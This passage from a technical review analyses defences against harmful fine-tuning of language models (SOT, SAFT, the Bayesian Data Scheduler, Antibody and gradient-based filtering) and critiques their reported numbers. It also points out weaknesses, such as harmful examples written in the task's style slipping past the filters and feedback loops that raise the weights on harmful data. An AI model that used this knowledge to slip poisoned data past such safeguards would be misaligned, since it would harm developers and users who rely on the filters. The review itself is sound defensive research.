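A different approach computes the weights before fine-tuning starts, based on how closely the task data resembles known safe and harmful data. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduces one such method, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT). Like the semantic loss, it builds on the earth mover's distance, but it moves weight between whole examples instead of probability between tokens.

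SOT runs each example through the original model and records the internal state at the last token. The cost of moving weight from one example to another is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their states. The task examples have weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and each of the 50 safe examples has a fixed weight of 1/50. A transport plan $T$ states how much weight to move from each task example to each safe one. The distance between the two sets is the cost of the cheapest plan:

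$$D(w, S) = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = w_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{50}.$$

The last condition requires every safe example to receive its share. The weights therefore have to cover the variety among the 50 safe examples and can't all go to task examples that resemble just one of them.

SOT also measures the distance to a harmful set $H$, and chooses the weights that minimise

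$$(1-\lambda)\,D(w, S) - \lambda\,D(w, H),$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. The first term pulls the weighted task data towards the safe set, and the second pushes it away from the harmful set.

Suppose there is one safe and one harmful reference example. Task example A has a distance of 0.2 from the safe reference and 0.7 from the harmful one, and B has distances of 0.6 and 0.1. Per unit of weight, A contributes 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.25 and B contributes 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.25, so moving weight from B to A lowers the total.

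The two references need very different amounts of data. The pull uses only 50 trusted examples, drawn from the same dataset as the harmless task data, and results were close to their best with 10 to 50. The push uses 5,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and works better with more. Harmful examples are easy to find in public datasets, so the scarce data is a few dozen checked task examples, which don't need to include refusals.

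Each reference corrects mistakes that the other would cause on its own. With the push alone, SOT gave a low weight to a polite refusal to reveal a singer's home address, apparently because it resembled the harmful dialogues. With the pull alone, it gave a high weight to a request to convert a list of explicit sexual terms to lower case. The combined method weighted both examples correctly.

### Weights against selection

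After learning the weights, SOT keeps the top 80% of the task examples and multiplies each one's loss by a weight in the final training, so its experiments can compare selection with weighting. The main test used 5,000 task examples, of which 500 were harmful exchanges from Anthropic's collection of attacks. The attack success rate comes from 1,000 unseen attacks in the same collection, and helpfulness is a score from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SlimOrca as the task:

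| Training | Attack success rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, equal weights | 42.6% | 3.764 |
| Random 80%, equal weights | 36.0% | 3.753 |
| All examples, SOT weights | 37.7% | 3.745 |
| SOT's top 80%, equal weights | 20.5% | 3.834 |
| SOT's top 80%, SOT weights | 19.7% | 3.895 |
| The same, pull only | 22.4% | 3.780 |
| The same, push only | 44.1% | 3.779 |
| The same, general safe set | 54.3% | 3.816 |
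| The same, different harmful set | 19.4% | 3.836 |

Selection alone achieved 22.1 points of the full method's 22.9-point improvement. Adding the weights improved the result by another 0.8 points, or eight answers in a thousand. Using the weights without selection lowered the rate by 4.9 points, slightly less than randomly discarding a fifth of the data did.

Differences of a few points may be chance. On two other tasks, both mathematics datasets, keeping a random 80% raised the rate by 2.8 and 7.9 points instead of lowering it. So the 0.8-point difference is no evidence that the weights help after selection, but the large gap between a random 80% and SOT's 80% is good evidence that its ranking works. A separate plot shows that nearly all the harmful examples rank near the bottom.

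There is also reason to doubt that the final training used meaningfully different weights at all. After the selection, the printed method applies another softmax to the learned weights:

$$w_i' = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{k \in \text{top}} e^{w_k}}.$$

But the learned weights already sum to one over 5,000 examples, so they average 0.0002. An example with 20 times the average weight has $w_i = 0.004$, and $e^{0.004}$ is about 1.004, so it would count only 0.4% more in training than an example with a weight of zero. As printed, the formula makes almost any set of weights nearly equal.

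The code may rescale the weights before the softmax. The appendix doesn't mention rescaling among the training settings, but it plots weights that average 0.77 for harmful examples and 1.01 for safe ones. Weights that sum to one over 5,000 examples can't be that large, so the researchers must have multiplied them by the number of examples, perhaps only for the plot. If the softmax used these larger numbers, an average safe example would count 1.27 times ($e^{0.24}$) as much as an average harmful one.

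Even then, the weights are mild. With every example kept, they would reduce the harmful examples' share of the total weight only from 10% to about 8%, so it is unsurprising that the attack success rate barely fell. To bring the share down to 1%, each harmful example would need about 0.09 times the weight of a safe one, and the SOT experiments include no weights that low. The experiments show that these weights do little compared with selection, but they don't show how well stronger downweighting would work. Weighting harmful examples that close to zero would be nearly a form of selection.

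Since the selection probably removed nearly all the harmful examples, most of the remaining 19.7% must have other causes. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can also weaken refusals, and the original model may already have answered some of the attacks, a fault that no weighting of the uploads can correct.

### Safe examples that resemble the task

Replacing the 50 task examples with general safe examples from BeaverTails raised the attack success rate to 54.3%, compared with 42.6% with no defence. This is probably because safe answers in BeaverTails cover the same subjects as harmful ones. A harmful dialogue in the task data may therefore resemble the safe set more than a grammar question does, so the method keeps the dialogue and drops the question.

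This suggests that SOT mostly learns to recognise the task, and discards whatever doesn't look like it. The results for DSIR fit this explanation, because DSIR looks only at words and short phrases. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 on four tasks, all from the SOT experiments:

| Method | SlimOrca | News topics (AGNews) | MetaMathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, equal weights | 42.6% | 29.1% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
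| SEAL | 36.1% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 39.2% |
| SAFT | 39.5% | 36.1% | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 64.8% | 25.1% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| DSIR | 23.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| SOT | 19.7% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 7.4% |

Of the methods in the table, DSIR came second on all four tasks and almost matched SOT on GSM8K. This came with lower accuracy on the news task, 75.7% compared with 85.9% for SOT. If counting words is enough to find most of the harmful examples, the test is fairly easy, because attacks on a chatbot look nothing like school mathematics. Harmful requests written in the style of the customer's task would be much harder to catch with any of these methods.

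SEAL did badly here, and with Llama 3 on SlimOrca it raised the rate from 23.8% to 42.0%. It had only 50 safe examples to learn from, instead of the 112,000 in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. The comparison comes from a paper introducing a competing method, and it used SEAL's default settings, which may not suit such a small safe set. Still, it is the only direct evidence here on SEAL with scarce safe data. A company with 50 trusted examples would do better to draw them from the customer's own task and use SOT or DSIR.

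### Filtering without a safe reference

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, present a method that uses almost no trusted data. SAFT, the third method in the table, is pure hard selection. It records the model's internal state for each task example and subtracts the average state. It then finds the direction $v$ along which the states vary most, and gives each example the score

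$$s_i = \langle h_i, v\rangle^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the centred state. Choi and colleagues expect harmful examples to lie far from the average along this direction, so SAFT drops every example whose score is above a threshold. Some versions average the score over several directions. The scores need no labels, and 100 labelled examples are enough to set the threshold and the number of directions.

In the SAFT paper's tests, which trained Llama 2 on 3,000 BeaverTails examples, a quarter of them harmful, SAFT lowered the share of harmful answers from 39.9% to 28.8%. Dropping the same number of examples at random lowered it only to 37.9%, so most of the benefit came from which examples SAFT dropped.

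SAFT is not very accurate. With 30% harmful data and a single direction, it caught 59% of the harmful examples, and 54% of the examples it removed were harmful. That means it removed about 980 examples, about 450 of them harmless, and left about 370 harmful examples in the training set. Even so, the model trained on the filtered data gave harmful answers 29.6% of the time, compared with 32.0% for a model trained only on the examples labelled harmless.

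Choi and colleagues conclude that some examples labelled harmless also damage safety and that SAFT removes some of them. Both training sets had about 2,000 examples, so a shorter training run can't explain the result. Some of the 2.4-point difference may be chance, since SAFT's results varied by almost a point between runs. The 32.0% may be more useful, because removing exactly the examples labelled harmful improved on ordinary training by only about nine points.

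### Learning the weights during fine-tuning

SEAL and SOT keep a fixed percentage of the data, which works well only if the company roughly knows how much of it is harmful. If 90% of the uploads were harmful, keeping the safest 80% would leave a training set that was 87.5% harmful, even with a perfect ranking. Weights that adapt to the dataset avoid this problem.

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which learns the weights while it fine-tunes the model. It treats both the weights and the model's parameters as unknowns and looks for values that are probable given the task data and the safe set. Parameters are more probable when they give a low loss on the safe examples and a low weighted loss on the task examples.

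The method draws probable values by taking ordinary gradient steps and adding a little random noise to each. It trains the model on safe examples and weighted task examples together, then updates the score of each task example in the batch, and repeats. Apart from the noise and a term for prior beliefs about the weights, each score changes by SEAL's loss gap multiplied by the slope of the weight function. Hu and colleagues also set the second loss in the gap to about zero, for the same reason as Shen and colleagues, so this method can't distinguish harmful examples from hard ones by loss alone either.

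The method produces the final model directly, whereas SEAL uses its weights to rank and cut the data, then fine-tunes again. Antibody, another defence, also reweights the task data while the model trains.

Hu and colleagues offer two versions. One learns a separate score for every task example and has to learn the scores again when new data arrives. The other trains a small network to predict an example's weight from the example itself, so the company can apply it to the next customer's uploads immediately.

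They report that the harmfulness score stayed very low, at about 1, under several kinds of attack, and that the method improved results by 74.4% when 90% of the task data was harmful. In their plots, almost all the harmful examples have low weights, whatever the proportion of harmful data. The results were much less stable in the SOT experiments, where the method cut the attack success rate on GSM8K from 40.3% to 13.2% but raised it on SlimOrca from 42.6% to 64.8%. SlimOrca is the most varied of the four tasks, so ordinary difficulty may have distorted the loss-based weights there, but the experiments don't test this.

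Hu and colleagues' safe set consists of harmful requests with safe answers, and the model trains on it throughout. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on those refusals rather than from the weights on the task data. Only a comparison with a model trained on the same mixture with equal weights would separate the two effects.

### Training on the safe set directly

Xiao and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for a bilevel method close to SEAL. They call the equal-weight mixture direct mixing. It minimises

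$$\rho\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the loss that goes to the task data. They used the same unsafe mixture as Shen and colleagues, with Llama 3 8B, and two different safe sets. These are the losses on safe examples that they kept out of training, where lower is better:

| Method | SlimOrca safe set | Anthropic preference data |
|---|---|---|
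| Task data only ($\rho = 1$) | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Direct mixing ($\rho = 0.5$) | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Bilevel weights | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Bilevel weights, rewritten answers | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Direct mixing achieved about two thirds of the bilevel method's improvement with the first safe set and nearly three quarters with the second, so most of the gain came from simply training on the safe data. The weights added a further improvement that was larger than the variation between runs.

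With a better choice of $\rho$, the gap might be smaller. Xiao and colleagues prove that the ideal bilevel solution beats direct mixing on the safe loss whenever $\rho$ exceeds

$$\rho_c = \frac{\Delta_{\text{task}}}{\Delta_{\text{safe}} + \Delta_{\text{task}}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ is the extra safe loss of the best model for the task data, and $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the task loss of the best model for the safe set. The proof gives no guarantee below this threshold. The experiment tested only two values of $\rho$, one of which left out the safe data.

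### Rewriting answers instead of discarding them

Dropping a harmful example also discards its question, which could have taught the model when to refuse. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the question and have the model write a new answer during training, while it learns from the safe set. The best version does this for the 10% of questions with the lowest current weights.

When the model writes several answers to one question, the method weights them by how likely the current model finds each one:

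$$\lambda_g = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta; x, y_g)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-\ell(\theta; x, y_{g'})}}.$$

If two answers have losses of 1 and 2, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In the safety experiment, however, the model wrote only one answer per question, so there were no other answers to weight it against. The improvement in the last row of the table therefore came from replacing the answers.

This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that most of the harm from fine-tuning disappeared when a model trained on its own answers. The loss on the unsafe task data fell from 1.25 to 1.02 with rewriting, but this gain is hard to interpret because a model nearly always has a low loss on text it wrote itself, whether or not the text is safe. Xiao and colleagues report losses and scores on general question-answering benchmarks but no attack success rates, so it isn't clear how often the resulting models refuse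 harmful requests.

### Weights for a few large groups

All the bilevel methods above need access to the fine-tuning process. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) instead treats fine-tuning as a black box that takes data weights and returns a trained model. Its method, LeGo-BiO, changes one weight slightly, runs the black box again and records how much each parameter changed. It then multiplies these changes by the gradient of the loss on trusted data to estimate how that weight affects the loss. The method still requires the trained model's parameters, so a service that returns only the model's answers would not be enough.

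Each round of updates takes one fine-tuning run per weight plus one more. Giving each of 5,000 task examples its own weight would therefore take 5,001 runs per round. The method is practical only for a few weights, such as one for each data source.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a language model using only two weights, one for the chosen responses in Anthropic's preference data and one for the rejected responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with LoRA, and their trusted data contained only chosen responses. The two weights sum to one, so the method had to learn only one number, and it was obvious in advance that the chosen responses should get more weight. The method reached about the same training loss as methods with full access to the fine-tuning process. This shows that the black-box estimate works in a simple case, but they did not measure safety, so it doesn't show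 that the method makes a model safer.

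## Weights that change as the model learns

SEAL and SOT rank the task data before the final training and keep that ranking throughout. But a refusal example that changes the model a lot at step 1 may hardly change it at step 500, and a model may need to relearn a refusal it had learned well. Other methods therefore recompute the weights during training, using signals such as the model's tendency to refuse, the safety examples it forgets, or the size of each example's gradient.

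### How quickly a ranking goes stale

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured how fast a ranking goes out of date. They scored 10,000 training examples by how closely each one's gradient matched the gradient on a target task. Forty training steps later, scores based on the old example gradients ranked the examples in nearly the same order as fresh scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.99. But the top 10% by the old scores missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the top 10% by fresh scores. Small errors matter most near the cut-off, and a few wrong swaps make up a larger share of a small selection than of a large one.

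Up-to-date scores don't fix a poor selection rule. When Su and colleagues selected the 1,000 highest-scoring examples for GSM8K, they ended up with only mathematics problems and no general instructions. The resulting model scored 13 points lower on GSM8K than one trained on a random selection. They did not measure safety.

A batch's influence on the final model also depends on when the model trains on it, at least in pretraining. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) reports that this influence was strong for a very brief period at the start, weak for a long stretch, and stronger again towards the end. Choosing data carefully in only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. If fine-tuning follows the same pattern, a method that needs several hundred steps to learn good weights may miss the period when they matter most.

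### Weighting by the tendency to refuse

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use the model's existing safety training to judge the task data. For a prompt $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, they compare the probability of the answer with that of a standard refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

$$r_i = \log\frac{P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in \text{batch}} e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

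The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ, and Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1. They draw the refusals at random from a list of 100 and recompute the weights at every step. A safe model should find a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, which gives the harmful example a low score. Here is a made-up batch of four:

| Example | Log-probability of answer | Log-probability of refusal | Score | Weight |
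|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem A | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.502 |
| Mathematics problem B | −12 | −13.5 | 1.5 | 0.304 |
| Mathematics problem C | −14 | −15 | 1 | 0.185 |
| Harmful request with harmful answer | −9 | −7 | −2 | 0.009 |

With equal weighting, each example would have a weight of 0.25, so the harmful one has lost 96% of its influence. The harmless examples also get unequal weights, with problem A counting 2.7 times as much as problem C for reasons unrelated to safety.

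The weights in a batch always sum to one, so a batch of only harmful examples trains the model at full strength. This hardly matters in the experiments, where at most 25% of the data is harmful and most batches have 16 examples. If 90% of the data were harmful, 19% of batches of that size would contain only harmful examples.

The formula also doesn't give more weight to scarce safety examples in the task data. If the answer to a harmful request is a refusal, its probability is close to that of the standard refusal, so its score is near zero. In the batch above, replacing the harmful answer with such a refusal would give that example a weight of 0.064, about a quarter of what it would get under equal weighting. Antibody can suppress harmful examples, but a developer who wants a few refusals to count for more needs another method.

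### What the weights add to Antibody

Antibody also changes the safety training that comes before fine-tuning. The developer trains the model to refuse while penalising the sharpness of the loss on harmful answers,

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi),$$

which is how far that loss could fall if the parameters moved a distance of at most $\rho$. When the sharpness is low, a small step towards harmful answers makes them only slightly more likely. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 GSM8K examples, 20% of which they had replaced with harmful ones:

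| Defence | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 23.94% | 10.90% |
| Sharpness penalty | 13.02% | 16.00% |
| Sharpness penalty and weights | 4.44% | 13.83% |
| Full method, with extra refusal training | 1.24% | 15.07% |

Adding the weights removed about two thirds of the harmful answers that remained after the sharpness penalty, but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The ablation has no row for the weights alone, so it doesn't show how well they would work on a model with ordinary safety training.

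Removing the harmful examples might work just as well. With no harmful data and no defence, ordinary fine-tuning gave 2.05% harmful answers and 12.23% accuracy. That run used 1,000 harmless problems instead of 800, but the result suggests a perfect filter would remove most of the danger here. Nguyen and colleagues did not include a filter such as SEAL among their baselines.

They did compare Antibody with a combination of Booster and Lisa, two defences that don't weight individual examples. Booster changes the original safety training, much as the sharpness penalty does. Lisa alternates between safety data and task data during fine-tuning and limits how far the model moves. For Llama 2 on GSM8K, the combination gave 1.29% harmful answers and 12.23% accuracy, compared with 1.24% and 15.07% for Antibody, so Antibody's advantage there was mostly in accuracy.

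The method also needs plenty of data. The main experiments used 4,972 harmful requests, each with both a refusal and a harmful answer. Cutting these to 1,000 raised the average rate of harmful answers over three tasks from 1.3% to 6.4%. That is still far below Booster's 39.3% with the same amount of data, but a developer with only a few dozen safety examples would not have 1,000 matched pairs.

### Long answers get low scores

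Antibody did much worse on open-ended instructions. These are the rates of harmful answers for Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data:

| Method | SST2 (film reviews) | AGNews (news topics) | GSM8K | AlpacaEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.29% | 34.57% | 23.94% | 39.48% |
| Lisa | 22.94% | 20.93% | 5.86% | 11.44% |
| Booster | 14.31% | 15.88% | 9.06% | 36.91% |
| Antibody | 1.48% | 1.24% | 1.24% | 24.18% |

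On AlpacaEval, Antibody gave more than twice as many harmful answers as Lisa. GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the reference answers about equally often (58.1% for Antibody and 57.6% for Lisa).

Answer length may be part of the reason. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so each extra token lowers the score. Suppose problem C in the batch above had a solution 20 tokens longer, with an average loss of 0.5 on each extra token. Its score would fall from 1 to −9, and its weight would be about a thousandth of the harmful example's. Nguyen and colleagues assume that all answers in a batch have similar lengths, but they fine-tune on tasks where the lengths clearly differ.

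In SST2 the correct answer is one word, "positive" or "negative", which easily gets a higher probability than a full-sentence refusal. Harmful answers are much longer, so length alone would separate the two groups. AlpacaEval's harmless answers are also long, so they don't have this advantage. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GSM8K solutions are fairly long too and the method worked there. The AlpacaEval models also trained for 100 epochs instead of 20, and Nguyen and colleagues ran that experiment only once. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would remove most of the length effect, if the code doesn't already do so.

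### When the weights follow a drifting model

Weights that depend on the current model create a feedback loop. The clearest evidence comes from Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently assigns it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how a model trained this way concentrates on a shrinking part of its data, which lowers the effective sample size and makes training unstable.

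Suppose 60% of the training responses to a certain kind of request are refusals and 40% are helpful, and the model starts with a 50% chance of refusing. Ordinary training settles at a 60% chance. DFT multiplies each response's share of the data by the model's current probability of producing it. If training settles each time before the weights change, the chance of refusing goes from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, and approaches 100%. If 60% of the responses were helpful instead, the chance would approach zero. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses this sharpening mathematically, and *PriFT* (2026) shows it in a trained model, where tokens that started out likely quickly approached a probability of one and many unlikely tokens stayed near zero.

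Antibody has the same kind of loop. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to harmful examples can make the model less safe, which raises the weights on those examples and makes it less safe still. In the made-up batch, if the refusal became 55 times less likely relative to the harmful answer, the harmful example's score would rise from −2 to 2 and its weight from 0.009 to 0.336. For a ten-token refusal, a one-third drop in each token's probability would be enough to cause this.

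The extra refusal training is meant to prevent this. During the original safety training, the developer simulates a step towards harmful answers and teaches the model to refuse even after that step. Across three tasks, this lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 3.7% to 1.3%.

The loop can also help the developer. As the model learns the task, harmless answers become more likely and their scores rise, while harmful examples get too little weight for their scores to rise as much. Nguyen and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups' scores widened during fine-tuning, even when the harmful data came from a different source. The method became much less safe when the learning rate was ten times the usual value, perhaps because a few large early steps can push the model past the point where the loop reverses.

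A trusted set of safe examples, like the one in the Bayesian Data Scheduler, provides a fixed reference for adjusting the weights. With 1,000 task examples, 10% of them harmful, Hu and colleagues report that 1.7% of the model's answers were harmful when it had 100 safe examples, and 1.2% when it had 1,000. On AlpacaEval, the rate was 2.3%. These rates may be somewhat too low, because Nguyen and colleagues found that training and test prompts overlapped in datasets that earlier work had drawn from the same source.

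Hu and colleagues also tested task data that was entirely harmful, and the rate was still only 1.8%. Because there were no harmless examples to weight more heavily, the weights could only shift influence from one harmful example to another. Most of the protection in that test must therefore have come from training on the safe set.

### Safety examples that models forget

The weights can also depend on which safety examples the model is likely to forget. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning erases some refusals much more easily than others, and that many of the same refusals are lost whatever the later task. The paper uses this finding to change the original safety training, before any customer uploads data.

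To find the fragile examples, they take a model that has already had safety training and fine-tune it on Alpaca with 10% harmful data. At several points during this rehearsal, the model answers all the requests in the safety set and a separate classifier checks the answers. If $h_i^t$ is 1 when the answer to request $i$ is harmful at check $t$ and 0 otherwise, the number of times the model has forgotten the example is

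$$F_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h_i^t > h_i^0\bigr],$$

where $h_i^0$ is the result before the rehearsal. An example with $F_i > 0$ goes into the vulnerable group, and the rest go into the other group.

Chen and colleagues then repeat the safety training from the start with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more training to whichever group is doing worse. Each group $g$ has a probability $q_g$ that the next batch comes from it. If $f_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta_q$ a step size, the idealised update is

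$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q f_g}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\eta_q f_k}}.$$

Suppose both groups start at 50%, the vulnerable group has a loss of 1.2, the other has a loss of 0.6, and the step size is 0.5. The vulnerable group's probability rises to 57% after one update and 65% after two. In practice, each step computes the loss only for the group drawn, and divides it by that group's probability so that rarely drawn groups aren't at a disadvantage. As the vulnerable group's loss falls, its probability stops rising.

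The equations weight whole groups, which also changes how much each example counts. If 400 of 2,000 safety examples were vulnerable and half the batches came from them, training would use each one four times as often as any other example. Chen and colleagues change the sampling instead of multiplying the loss, which avoids the extra noise that An and colleagues found with large weights.

The loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss after a small change to the parameters that makes the group's refusals less likely. The second gradually replaces the first during training, so the model learns to refuse and then to keep refusing when its parameters change.

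The experiments used 2,000 safety examples and trained all the parameters of Llama 2 7B. After later fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, the rate of harmful answers over four tasks averaged 24.8% with the method and 34.5% with ordinary safety training. Average task performance was slightly higher with the method, at 56.8% compared with 56.2%. When the later data was harmless, the method also lowered the rate of harmful answers on SST2 from 23.1% to 12.4%.

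Further tests on SST2 show how much the grouping and the changing probabilities contribute:

| Safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.87% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26% |
| Other group only | 33.98% |
| Fixed sampling, inverse to group frequency | 28.64% |
| Full method without groups | 26.42% |
| Full method, 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.08% |
| Full method | 20.00% |

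Half of the improvement came without any grouping, presumably from the training with changed parameters, and the other half came from the grouping. Fixed sampling did 8.6 points worse than sampling that adapted during training. This is the most direct evidence here that changing the weights helps, but it is one comparison on one task, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether the fixed version also trained with changed parameters.

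Chen and colleagues also reused the groups they had found with Llama 2 for Qwen2.5-7B. After five epochs of fine-tuning, the rate was 22.1%, compared with 33.1% after ordinary safety training. A company might therefore need only one rehearsal for several models.

Even so, the protected Llama models gave harmful answers to 20% to 31% of the test prompts, depending on the task. The rate on SST2 also rose with the share of harmful data, reaching 25.3% when a fifth of the data was harmful. The weights change only during the original safety training, so they can't adjust to what a customer uploads later.

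### Dropping task examples with large gradients

A company that has no safety data could look at the size of each task example's gradient. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a large gradient marks an example whose answer differs greatly from what a safety-trained model would write. Training on such an example may then undo some of the safety training.

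They first tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients raised these rates to 18.4% and 15.1%. Random examples raised them to 12.7% and 9.8%, and examples with gradients closest to the median raised them to 5.8% and 4.9%.

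The full method chooses examples afresh in every batch. It drops those whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which removes about a third. It then computes the gradient for each remaining example and keeps the ones closest to the median, up to 20% of the batch. Bach and colleagues trained three models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, one after another. These are the average attack success rates (ASR) and task accuracies over the stages of training:

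| Examples kept | Qwen2.5-7B ASR | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B ASR | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen3-4B ASR | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 59.1% | 44.2% | 46.5% | 16.6% | 54.2% |
| Random | 31.1% | 58.9% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 11.8% | 55.0% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 60.9% | 18.3% | 46.4% | 6.0% | 58.1% |
| Low gradients | 8.4% | 60.1% | 13.3% | 44.5% | 3.0% | 56.3% |

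Low-gradient examples were the safest, but they gave accuracy 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than moderate-gradient ones. Bach and colleagues describe high-gradient examples as the worst for both safety and the task, but they give accuracy figures only for the other groups.

Much of the benefit may come from the loss filter, which takes little compute. Keeping up to 60% of each batch for Qwen3 instead of 20% gave an attack success rate of 6.6%, hardly worse than 6.0%. The loss filter leaves about 68% of the batch, so in that run the gradient-based selection removed only about one in eight of the remaining examples. A run with the loss filter alone would show whether the gradients are worth computing.

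Answer length is another possible explanation. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 54.6 in the moderate group and 201.7 in the low group. Averaging the loss over more tokens tends to shrink the gradient, because the gradients from different tokens point in different directions. If those directions were independent, length alone would make the high-gradient group's average gradient about 4 times that of the low group, but the actual ratio was 12. Bach and colleagues describe the high-gradient examples as mismatches of format, where a chatty model has to learn a terse answer. They don't report testing a filter that simply drops short answers, which would be a useful baseline.

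Antibody and the gradient filter can therefore treat the same example in opposite ways. Antibody can give a one-word label a very high weight because it is short, while the gradient filter tends to drop short answers.

Bach and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in particular examples and not in large steps, because gradient clipping barely helped. The best clipping threshold they tried lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2%. But ordinary clipping shrinks the gradient of a whole batch, so a bad example keeps its share of the update. A fairer test would clip each example separately, which amounts to giving it the weight

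$$w_i = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{G_i}\right),$$

where $G_i$ is the size of its gradient and $c$ is the limit. This would also show whether high-gradient examples need to go or only need to count for less.

### When the model's judgement is already damaged

All three signals assume that the model starts out reasonably safe. Of the three, Antibody's fails most directly when earlier fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, because the model then assigns higher probability to harmful answers than to refusals. Harmful examples can therefore start with high weights, and the feedback loop may raise them further. Computing the scores with a frozen copy of the original safe model would break the loop, but the scores would no longer improve as the model learned the task. Nguyen and colleagues don't report trying this.

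The gradient filter would fail less visibly. A safe model usually has a high loss on a harmful answer, so the filter will probably drop it. Once the model has learned to give such answers, their loss and gradients are no longer unusual, and the filter can let them through. The damaged model now has a high loss on refusals, so the filter may discard the examples that could repair it. Bach and colleagues tested only harmless task data, so their results don't show how often this happens.

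Filtering examples by gradient size can fail even when the model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues found that after they applied their sharpness penalty, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones. A developer who combined that penalty with a filter that removes examples with large gradients might throw out harmless examples and keep harmful ones.

Vulnerability-aware alignment uses a separate classifier to find forgotten examples, so a damaged model doesn't judge its own answers. But it counts forgetting only for requests that the model answered safely before the rehearsal. If the model already answered a request unsafely, $h_i^0$ is 1, the count stays at zero, and the example goes into the group assumed to be less vulnerable. Later training can partly correct this, because if that group contains many poorly learned refusals, its loss will be high and it will get more batches.

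The Bayesian Data Scheduler can repair the model while it learns the weights, but it is still sensitive to a bad start. Hu and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their weights, that an error at step $t$ of $T$ contributes to the final error in proportion to $T - t$, so in a run of 100 steps, an error at step 1 counts 99 times as much as an equal error at step 99. A developer with a damaged model and a small safe set could therefore train on the safe set first and weight the task data only once the model refuses reliably again.

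## Weighting safe and unsafe responses in preference training

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs, already includes a weight that changes as the model learns, whereas researchers have to add one in supervised fine-tuning. Most of the methods below change DPO's weight to make models safer. Some also change which response in a pair counts as the better one, and this matters more than changing the weight.

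### The weight inside the DPO loss

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before preference training, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, define

$$m = \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m),$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The reward margin, $m$, grows as the model makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The gradient of the loss is

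$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)\bigr].$$

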